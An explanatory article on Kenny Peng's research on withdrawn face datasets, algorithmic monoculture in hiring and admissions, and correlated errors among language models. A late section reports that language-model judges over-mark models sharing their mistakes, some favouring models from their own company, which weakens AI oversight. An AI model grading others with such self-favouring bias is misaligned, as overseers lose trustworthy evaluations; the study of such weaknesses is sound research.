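# Kenny Peng: Path from Princeton to Cornell Tech, and Research

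## Who is Kenny Peng, and what did the Princeton research find?

Kenny Peng is a computer scientist who studies how algorithms, and the data behind them, affect society. He studied mathematics at Princeton University, in the class of 2022, and went on to a PhD at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus. His work bears on the concern in AI governance that one flaw can affect many institutions when they rely on the same few systems. He and his co-authors have modelled markets in which many employers or colleges use one algorithm, and measured how often different language models make the same mistake. They have also argued for using sparse autoencoders as a tool for discovery; these are networks that split a model's representation of a text into separate features. An earlier study, from Princeton, tracked face datasets that stayed in use after their creators withdrew them.

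A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training starts with a network full of arbitrary numbers. A procedure compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce and judge text. It first learns to predict the next fragment of a passage, and further training on example answers and graded attempts turns it into an assistant. Face recognition systems learn from labelled photographs in much the same way. Once training ends, anyone who has the model can copy and run it without the data.

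### Path and collaborators

As an undergraduate, Peng worked with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who studies the social effects of computing, and Arunesh Mathur, then a researcher at Princeton. While their project was still under way, Peng described it in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

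The later work comes mostly from a group around Cornell. Nikhil Garg, an assistant professor at Cornell Tech, builds and evaluates public-interest AI systems, often with government agencies, according to Garg's academic website. Emma Pierson, now at Berkeley, develops data science and machine learning methods to study inequality and healthcare, according to NISO's *Emma Pierson*. Jon Kleinberg of Cornell studies algorithms, networks and their consequences for society. A record in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Kenneth Peng*, helps distinguish Peng from others with the same name. It gives a Princeton affiliation and lists a 2024 paper on recommendations with Garg, Pierson, Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan.

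Peng was a 2025-2026 fellow of the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation concerned with technology and society, hosted by Cornell Tech (Siegel Family Endowment, *Kenny Peng*). As of 7 October 2026, *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) listed Peng's affiliation as Cornell University. SIGecom's *EC 2026 Accepted Papers*, the programme of a conference on economics and computation, lists Peng at Cornell Tech for the same paper. Neither gives a job title.

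That paper extends the interest in shared systems to New York City high school admissions, in which eighth-graders rank programs and a central algorithm assigns the seats. If a recommender steers many pupils to the same good program, the program fills up and some of them cannot get in. Chiang and colleagues therefore capped the number of recommendations per program and tested the method in a randomised trial. Of the 444 pupils who received recommendations, 16.4% ranked a recommended program, while 10.5% of the 822 controls ranked one they would have been recommended. The evidence that recommendations helped pupils get places in these programs is weaker (5.6% against 3.3%, p = 0.071).

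### The study of withdrawn face datasets

In April 2019, two heavily used image collections of people disappeared from their official websites. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, held about ten million photographs of supposed celebrities. Many were fairly ordinary people, and nobody had asked for their consent. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, came from video of people walking around Duke University's campus and was made to test software that tracks several people across several cameras. Researchers and journalists had reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both collections.

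In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) asked what the dataset withdrawals had achieved. They listed 54 face and person recognition datasets, each with at least 100 citations, and chose the two most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn. They also included Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of faces from Yahoo News articles. LFW was still available, but it was among the most cited on the list and dated from 2007, so they could study it over a long period.

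Researchers often cite a dataset's paper for its ideas without using the images. Others use a derivative dataset (one made by copying, relabelling or extending an earlier one) and cite only that, so counting citations would not have been enough. The team first searched the text of citing papers for derivatives, then collected every paper in the Semantic Scholar database that cited an original or one of the better-known derivatives. This gave 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. For each dataset, they sampled 20% of the papers or 400, whichever was fewer, spread across the years of publication. Peng read all 946 sampled papers and recorded whether each one used the data and, if so, which version.

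Both withdrawn datasets were still in regular use. Peng and colleagues found these uses in sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals:

| How papers in the 2020 sample used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Through the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Through a derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Through a pre-trained model | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full collection would contain several hundred such uses. The true number is probably higher, because the team had no systematic way to find every derivative and looked only at published research. However, some of the 2020 papers may have been in review or partly finished when the datasets were taken down. The figures show that use continued on a large scale, but it is unclear whether withdrawal reduced it, because no one knows how many papers would have used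 the data had it stayed online.

Part of the explanation is that the data was still available. The team could still find the original MS-Celeb-1M on file-sharing and archive sites. They found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derivatives containing its images could be downloaded. One of them, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses.

The withdrawals were also vague. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the dataset's website simply went offline. Neither team told other researchers to stop using the data, whereas the creators of Tiny Images, another dataset withdrawn after criticism, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. After the two 2019 withdrawals, people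 asked on Reddit where they could still get the data, and two of the five posts that Peng and colleagues found mentioned or alluded to the privacy investigations.

### How harm escaped the creators' control

Withdrawing a dataset removes only one copy, and most of the use had moved elsewhere. Derivatives are easy to make because someone else has already collected the data. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of cropped images from the original video, and as far as the team could determine, a program could produce it without any human labelling. It serves a different task, recognising the same person across different cameras, and it became far more popular than the original dataset. Peng and colleagues judged that 21 of the 41 derivatives they examined enabled an application that raised new ethical questions. One of them adds masks to the faces in LFW so that developers can train systems to identify people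 who have covered their faces, including some who may have done so to avoid being identified. Seven others add labels for traits such as gender, race or "attractiveness".

Pre-trained models also extend the dataset's influence. The team found 21 repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that had offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 of them still did. A developer who downloads one of these models can use it to recognise faces without having the dataset's photographs, so deleting the photographs doesn't prevent that use.

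Licences should have limited some of this. The one for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but it was unclear whether that restriction covered models trained on the images. Only three of the 21 repositories repeated it. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. To find out how practitioners viewed such restrictions, Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions they found through Google. Most were about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a similar restriction. One commenter wrote that more or less everybody assumes data licences do not bind models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of PyTorch and Keras, two widely used software libraries that come with ImageNet models, thought such use was generally fine but would give no official answer. Fourteen threads are thin evidence about an industry,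 and the team called this part of the study tentative and anecdotal.

A dataset can become more dangerous over time even if it stays where its creators put it. When LFW appeared, face recognition was too poor for much commercial use. In 2010, the best reported accuracy on the easiest version of the LFW test was 84.5%. By 2021 it was 99.9%, and companies were quoting LFW scores in their advertising. Using archived copies of the LFW website, Peng and colleagues counted 3 commercial entries among the 38 results posted before 2014, and 41 among the 49 posted after 2016. A high LFW score could reassure buyers even though the dataset represents many demographic groups poorly, and in 2019 a disclaimer against drawing that conclusion was added to its website. LFW's creators had originally presented the variety of its faces as a strength compared with laboratory photographs.

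ImageNet's history is harder to attribute to technical progress. In 2019, researchers drew attention to racist and misogynistic labels in its categories for people, about a decade after its release. The labels would have been offensive in 2009 too. The Princeton team hypothesizes, but does not test, that researchers had more incentive to look for such problems by 2019 because the public cared more, critical papers had become easier to publish, and norms about researchers' responsibilities had shifted.

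The last weakness is in record-keeping. Many sciences keep data in shared archives with permanent identifiers. None of the 38 datasets in the study had such an identifier or sat in such an archive, and the team could not locate three of them. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper had used. Seven papers, for example, mentioned a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M without identifying which of several cleaned versions it was. A reviewer who wants to enforce a withdrawal can do little with a reference like that. Withdrawal also made the records worse, since the official copies of both licences disappeared along with the websites.

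### The stewardship proposal and its cost

Most earlier proposals dealt with the point at which a dataset is created. The influential *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) asks creators to document what a dataset contains and what it is for, but acknowledges that they cannot anticipate every possible use or misuse. Peng and colleagues start from that difficulty and argue for dataset stewardship, which means looking after a dataset's use throughout its life. They separate blame from responsibility, because someone who did not cause a harm may still be well placed to prevent it.

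The team argues that dataset creators should write licences that state whether the terms extend to trained models, and should keep the documentation in a permanent archive. Creators could require permission for any derivative outside a pre-approved list, and could review each request for access to riskier data. If they withdraw a dataset, they should say so openly wherever copies or derivatives remain. Conference committees have leverage because researchers need them to publish. A committee can require authors to name their datasets precisely, confirm that they kept to the terms and check for withdrawals. The team also suggests, more tentatively, that conferences review plans for a dataset before anyone collects it. It wants users to ask whether the data suits their purpose, and the field to study old datasets routinely instead of waiting for a scandal. The team did not want to leave oversight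 to university ethics boards, which it considered a poor fit for research on datasets.

All this takes time, mostly from creators. Some of them told the team that their work already earns too little credit and that a duty of lifelong care might discourage people from doing it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this tension and argue that the field should reward dataset work better. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, commenting on press coverage of the research, calls the idea noble but expects that an independent steward would struggle to find funding and that stewardship would struggle to gain recognition in a field that prizes record-breaking results. That objection seems right about creators but weaker against the proposals for conferences, where checking for withdrawn datasets adds little work to a review that happens anyway.

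The proposal also has limits that better funding would not remove. It relies on people being willing to cooperate and does not cover malicious or careless users, or harms outside research. Stewards cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Erasing every copy would also hinder research, because researchers need old datasets to examine what a deployed system learned from them.

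### What happened to the idea after 2021

Later work has mostly extended these findings and tried to turn them into procedures. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, identified several datasets that kept circulating after withdrawal. They proposed that each withdrawal include a risk assessment, a timeline, a means of appeal and a plan for what happens afterwards, and that the field build a central archive to track such changes. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the Princeton study, also tells researchers in its code of ethics not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises practitioners to plan for deprecated datasets, with checks at each stage of a project.

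The largest test so far involved LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the list, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 suspect links, which holders of older copies could use to clean their own. This was much closer to stewardship than just taking the list offline, but developers had already trained image generators on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion, and cleaning the list didn't change those models. Peng and colleagues had described the same problem on a much smaller scale in 2021.

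### REFORMS

Peng also took part in a broader Princeton-led effort to improve research that relies on machine learning. REFORMS, which Kapoor, Cantrell, Peng and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2024, is a checklist for scientists in any field who use machine learning to support a scientific claim. Its 32 questions, which come with guidelines for answering them, are grouped into eight modules that range from a study's goals through data quality and reproducibility to the limits of its conclusions. One module covers data leakage, in which information from the test examples gets into training and makes a model look more accurate than it is. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on the contents; Peng is listed third and Narayanan last. The checklist depends on honest and competent answers, and a completed form doesn't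 prove that a result is sound. But it gives referees specific information to request, much as the dataset study recommended that conference committees ask authors exactly which data they had used.

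## What happens when many employers or colleges use the same algorithm?

At Cornell Tech, Peng and Garg studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions use the same algorithm to judge people. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. In the opposite case, polyculture, each institution judges applicants independently.

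Critics of monoculture have mostly feared systemic exclusion, in which every firm rejects the same applicant. Someone whom one firm underrates may do better at another that uses a different method, but if all firms use the same score, a low score seems to rule the applicant out everywhere. The formal study of monoculture began with a different concern, the quality of the people firms hire.

### Two firms and a better algorithm

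*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate would be equally good for either firm, but the firms have only imperfect rankings of the candidates. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

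Under two conditions on the rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the humans and that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, their two hires are worse on average than if both had kept their human evaluators. This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

The loss falls on the firm that hires second, which gets the algorithm's runner-up if both firms use the algorithm. With its own ranking, it would often get its own first choice. One of the conditions is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee may do better to meet again the next day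 and make a new ranking of the remaining candidates than to hire the second person on its original list.

The other condition is that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately, because the rival leaves better candidates. A firm that adopts the algorithm therefore harms its rival slightly, and neither firm considers that harm.

### A market with many firms

This model has only two firms, and its candidates accept whatever offer they get. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to many firms and to applicants with preferences of their own. Their model also describes colleges and students.

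Each applicant has a true value, v, and every firm prefers applicants with higher values. Firms cannot observe v and have only an estimate, v + X, where X is random noise. Under monoculture, X is drawn once per applicant, so all firms have the same estimate. Under polyculture, X is drawn separately for each of the m firms, so their estimates are v + X₁, v + X₂, ..., v + Xₘ. Applicants rank the firms in random order. Each firm has the same number of places, there are fewer places in total than applicants, and everyone prefers a match to none.

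Peng and Garg assume that the market ends in a stable matching, an assignment in which no applicant and firm would both rather be matched with each other than keep what they have. When the pool of applicants is very large, economists can describe a stable matching with cutoffs. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate is above its cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best. The cutoffs must be at the level where the accepted offers exactly fill the places. Since the firms in this model are alike, they all have the same cutoff, P.

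An applicant's chance of a place then comes down to one comparison:

- Under monoculture, the applicant gets a place if v + X is above P.
- Under polyculture, the applicant gets a place if v plus the highest of X₁, …, Xₘ is above P.

The cutoff is higher under polyculture. Applicants have several chances to clear it, so at the monoculture cutoff too many of them would succeed.

### Why independent judgment can select better applicants

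Suppose that half the applicants have value 1 and half have value 0, that there are places for half of all applicants, and that the noise in an estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between -2 and 2. A single estimate is a poor guide because the noise range is four times as wide as the gap between the two groups. Under monoculture, the cutoff is 0.5. A stronger applicant clears it if the noise is above -0.5, which happens 62.5% of the time. A weaker applicant needs noise above 0.5, which happens 37.5% of the time.

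Independent firms do better, and the improvement grows with their number:

| Who judges | Cutoff | Stronger applicants with a place | Weaker applicants with a place | Stronger applicants with their top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared algorithm | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 independent firms | 1.28 | 67.4% | 32.6% | 42.9% |
| 5 independent firms | 1.84 | 81.9% | 18.1% | 28.9% |
| 10 independent firms | 1.98 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 25.5% |
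| 25 independent firms | 2.00 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

With 25 firms, the cutoff is almost 2. A weaker applicant almost never reaches it, since the noise never exceeds 2. A stronger applicant reaches it at any given firm about a quarter of the time, and has less than a 0.1% chance of missing it at all 25.

Peng and Garg prove that this happens whenever the noise has thin tails, meaning roughly that very large errors are rarer than under an exponential distribution. The bell curve meets this condition, although it needs more firms than uniform noise does. As the number of firms grows, applicants above a certain value become almost certain to get a place, and those below it almost certain not to. The outcome combines the firms' information even though they don't share it. This holds even if each firm's own judgment is very poor, so many bad independent evaluators can select better people than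 one much more accurate algorithm that everyone shares. With only two firms the gain is small, as Kleinberg and Raghavan had also found.

### What applicants gain and lose

The comparison is less one-sided for applicants. Under monoculture, anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so every applicant who gets a place gets their top choice. In the example, half of all applicants get their top choice under monoculture, compared with about one in eight with 25 independent firms. Earlier research on school lotteries similarly found that more pupils get their first choice when all schools use the same lottery number for a pupil than when each school draws its own.

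A weaker applicant in the example is better off under monoculture. For a stronger applicant, the better system depends on how much risk they are willing to take. Monoculture gives them a 62.5% chance of a job at their favourite firm and no job otherwise. With independent evaluators, they are nearly certain to get a job somewhere, but have only a 25% chance of getting one at their favourite firm. These comparisons assume that the shared algorithm is exactly as noisy as the independent evaluators.

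The model also changes the argument about systemic exclusion. If the number of places is fixed, monoculture affects who is excluded but not how many people are. Rejections cluster on the same people, but offers cluster too, so the cutoff is lower and the same number of applicants get places. Of 2,000 applicants in the example, 1,000 get nothing under either system. Under monoculture, 375 of those 1,000 are stronger applicants, compared with about one when there are 25 independent firms. Monoculture therefore excludes more of the people whom firms would have wanted had they known more. Peng and Garg add that their results do not address the concern that a shared algorithm could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

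Applying widely also helps less under monoculture, because every firm uses the same estimate of an applicant. Under polyculture, each application gets a new estimate. Suppose that everyone else in the example applies to all 25 independent firms. A stronger applicant who can afford only one application has a 25% chance of a place, compared with 76% for five applications and 94% for ten. Under monoculture, the chance is 62.5% in every case. Applying costs money, so polyculture favors people who can afford more applications. Peng and Garg cite 2021-2022 figures from the Common App, a shared US college application system, showing that applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Unequal access also hurts colleges, since a weaker student with many applications can take a place from a stronger student with few.

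The proofs rely on applicants having random preferences, which is unrealistic because many people want to go to the same places. Peng and Garg therefore simulated 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 places each, and varied how much the applicants agreed about the firms. All three effects were in the same direction as in the proofs.

### When the highest estimate misleads

The advantage of polyculture depends heavily on the kind of noise in colleges' judgments. Peng and Garg (2024) returned to independent judgment in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, using a more general model in which colleges can differ in size and students can have any preferences. The earlier result still holds with thin-tailed noise, but with long-tailed noise the market comes close to picking students at random as the number of colleges grows.

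Noise is long-tailed if an error that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed a slightly higher one too. For example, suppose the noise is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x. The two groups of applicants still have values 1 and 0, and there are still places for half of the applicants. A single shared estimate gives places to 61.8% of the stronger applicants and 38.2% of the weaker, much as before. If 25 colleges make independent estimates instead, the figures are 50.5% and 49.5%.

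The cutoff in that market has risen to about 37. A stronger applicant needs noise above 36 to reach it, which has a probability of about 2.8% at each college. A weaker applicant needs noise above 37, which has a probability of about 2.7%. Nearly everyone admitted gets in because some college made a very large error in their favour, and a true advantage of 1 barely improves an applicant's chances. With uniform noise, that same advantage determined whether an applicant could reach the cutoff at all.

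Peng and Garg explain the difference by comparing two ways of grading students who take many tests. Average marks will reveal the better student as long as the noise has a finite mean. A market with independent colleges is more like grading on the best mark, because a student needs only one offer. The best mark is a good guide only when large errors have a natural limit. Exponential noise is an intermediate case, and the number of colleges made little difference in simulations that used it. Neither theory paper measures which kind of noise real employers or colleges have, so neither can show whether independent judgment would help in a particular market.

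The 2024 paper also relaxes the assumption that all colleges want the same students. Its results still hold for any large group of colleges that agree among themselves, even if the rest of the market has quite different preferences, though a small share of the group's colleges may have to be excluded. In this case, the results describe a student's chance of an offer from at least one college in the group. Monoculture might look worse if firms' needs differed more widely. Peng and Garg expected a shared score to underweight an applicant's fit with a particular firm, but they did not model this.

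### Are independent judges really independent?

Real evaluators make many of the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents, and that algorithms from different developers often learn from overlapping data. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that started the debate. The more evaluators' errors overlap, the less it helps to consult many of them, so Peng and others later tested real language models in a simulated labour market.

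Hedden and Raghavan accept the argument about fixed places and agree that polyculture selects better people than an equally accurate shared algorithm. But they object that a shared algorithm could combine all the independent estimates. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and bell-curve noise. A monoculture that used the average of the firms' estimates selected the best people, polyculture did almost as well, and an ordinary monoculture did noticeably worse. Averaging works best because each decision draws on all the information, whereas polyculture relies on the single highest estimate. The weakness therefore comes from using too little information, which a shared algorithm need not do. But someone would have to collect every firm's judgment first, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that this may defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

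### Do the places always fill?

Real hiring may never reach a stable matching. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of people, in a single round. If every firm interviews the top scorers, they make offers to the same few people and many jobs stay empty, so monoculture does reduce the number of people who find work.

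Firms can avoid this by interviewing candidates that other firms don't. In equilibrium, a firm might interview the top tenth of candidates and the third tenth but skip the second. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of the pool, N firms that behave this way hire almost N times as many people as N firms that all interview the top scorers, and central planning would barely increase that number. But to do this, a firm must know how many competitors are interviewing each candidate. Baek and colleagues show that a firm would need an impractical amount of its own hiring data to infer this, so the platform would have to disclose it.

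*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated freight market, where 50 agents built on commercial language models chose among 20 carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier. Capacity limits and rising prices then spread the demand among carriers, and showing agents each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third.

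Hiring data also shows why fixed places matter so much to the argument. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics scored all of them based on how applicants played online games. Its software recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so rejecting one applicant did not make room for another. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would have produced.

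That excess is weaker evidence of harm from monoculture than it may seem. An applicant who is a poor fit for most jobs will fail at many firms even if the firms' errors are independent. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline, but the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality could have done little to make rejections cluster. A recommendation is also only a step towards a job. If the number of jobs stays the same, a stricter or looser filter changes who competes for them more than how many people get one.

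### Bias and unequal correlation

The pymetrics data is more troubling on bias, which Peng and Garg had left out. Across all positions combined, selection rates met the usual US guideline that each racial group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately. Although the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, 10.6% of positions fell significantly short of that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

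Monoculture can also create inequality when no single ranking is biased, so checking colleges one at a time would not reveal it. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, consider two groups of students with the same spread of scores at every college, but one group's scores agree more closely from college to college. Students in that group are more likely to end up with no place, because a rejection at one college makes rejection at the next more likely. The closer agreement also lowers the cutoffs, which helps the other group. Castera and colleagues prove this for two colleges, and for any number under symmetry assumptions.

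### What if firms can choose?

In Peng and Garg's model, firms under monoculture must all use the shared estimate. In Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier model, firms choose their source of advice. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos extend that earlier model to any number of firms and sources in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They prove that when no firm could gain by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve.

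The proof compares each firm's hire under that best combination with what happens when firms choose for themselves. If another firm has already hired that candidate, the candidate's value still counts in the total. Otherwise the candidate is available, and the firm could expect to hire someone at least as good by switching to the better source. Since it has no reason to switch, it must already expect a hire that good. One of these two cases accounts for at least half of the best possible total.

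Robert Kleinberg and colleagues call the answer reassuring, but the guarantee is loose because it allows the loss of nearly half the value. They construct a market where the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. The bound also requires every source to be at least as likely to rank two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order is only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the guaranteed share falls from a half to about 39%, and if rankings can be arbitrarily bad, no fixed share is guaranteed. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be in Peng and Garg's market, where applicants also choose.

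## Do different language models make different mistakes?

Employers who use language models from different companies could be close to monoculture or to polyculture, depending on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Peng and Nikhil Garg measured that overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The first three contributed equally.

### Measuring shared mistakes

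Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because it would include the questions that both models got right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated.

Two of their three datasets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For the third, the team had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The team also rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand.

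Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair still agreed 42.3% of the time. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The team knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

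Models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after the team accounted for accuracy and other available features. Sharing a base architecture, which the team could check only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had neither in common. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed more often than two average models, by about 14 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face.

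The résumé ratings have no answer key, so the team treated the human rating as correct and compared how far each model differed from it. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of that correlation would appear even if the models were independent, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

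Better models might share more mistakes because they get the easy questions right and miss only the misleading ones. An error in the answer key would also add apparent shared mistakes, since good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may choose those more often.

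*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure also uses the probability a model assigns to each option, so it can distinguish a near tie from a confident choice. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests difficulty is not the main explanation. But the two studies are not fully independent, because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

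Random choice is also a weak baseline when one wrong option is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline to test 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models towards the same wrong answer. On average, shared errors still exceeded this baseline. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most, by a text-compression measure, as for those whose writing differed least. But the baseline does not account for some questions being harder for every model, so difficulty could explain part of the remaining excess.

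### When one model marks another

Developers often use one language model to grade other models' answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Shared mistakes distort the results. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right. Both are wrong on the other 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of these, the judge marks all 12 as correct because they match its own, and the weaker model appears to score 72% instead of 60%.

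A model that is better than its judge has the opposite problem, because the judge marks it down when the model is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge on Helm. Some judges inflated scores most for models from their own company. The team recommends testing each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers.

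In this test, the judge's own multiple-choice answers served as the answer key. Goel and colleagues came closer to normal practice by having nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team accounted for accuracy, so using a judge from another company does not remove the bias if the two models make similar mistakes. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

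### The hiring simulation

Kim and colleagues then used the résumé ratings to simulate a labour market. In the first test, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms using a varied set of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. If they had all used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and excluded the other 75%.

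As with the pymetrics data, the gap between 20% and 0.3% overstates the effect of shared mistakes, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job. The test also leaves out the constraint that each person can take only one job.

A second set of simulations included that limit, with 60 applicants competing for 30 firms that had one place each. The team used it to check three of Peng and Garg's predictions about monoculture:

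| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms hire fewer of the best applicants | Held: among markets that used language models, the best applicants were least likely to find a place when all firms used the same one |
| Applicants who get a place do so at firms they prefer | Held: they did best when all firms used the same model |
| Sending many applications helps less | Held: 30 applications instead of one made a place about twice as likely with a shared model, and about seven times as likely with random choice |

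The firms did best when they used only the newest models from the five companies in the study. These models were more correlated than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost diversity. Peng and Garg's theory had assumed that all models were equally accurate, but an employer choosing between real models may have to give up some accuracy to get independence.

The result about firms depends on the 450 hand ratings of how well 30 applicants fit 15 jobs, and such ratings are subjective. The applicants and jobs came from a few fields, mainly computing, consulting and finance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

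In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models released in 2025 or later, both before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Each model chose between two generated applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models better at matching skills to jobs, so some of the increase may be agreement about weaker candidates. But eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older applicants, and the share rejected by all ten after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

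### Recent models and larger panels

More recent commercial models still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open models. The correlations among the commercial models hardly changed after accounting for how difficult the smaller models found each pair. Two models that are both wrong about a pair must have picked the same response, so this result shows that the models fail on the same pairs, not that they would choose the same wrong answer from several.

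Statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding more diverse judges helps only if they are accurate enough. Adding the five small models and three Gemini models raised the effective number to 3.8 but slightly lowered the accuracy of the majority vote, from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the same addition raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%.

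In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) criticizes Kim and colleagues' approach, arguing that correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions. In the first case, all three fail the first question, and each fails a different one of the others. In the second, each pair of models fails one question together, and no model fails the fourth. In both cases, each model gets half the questions wrong and any two models fail exactly one question together, so every pairwise measure is the same. But a system that always picked the best model for each question would get three right in the first case and four in the second, while a majority vote would get three right in the first and only one in the second.

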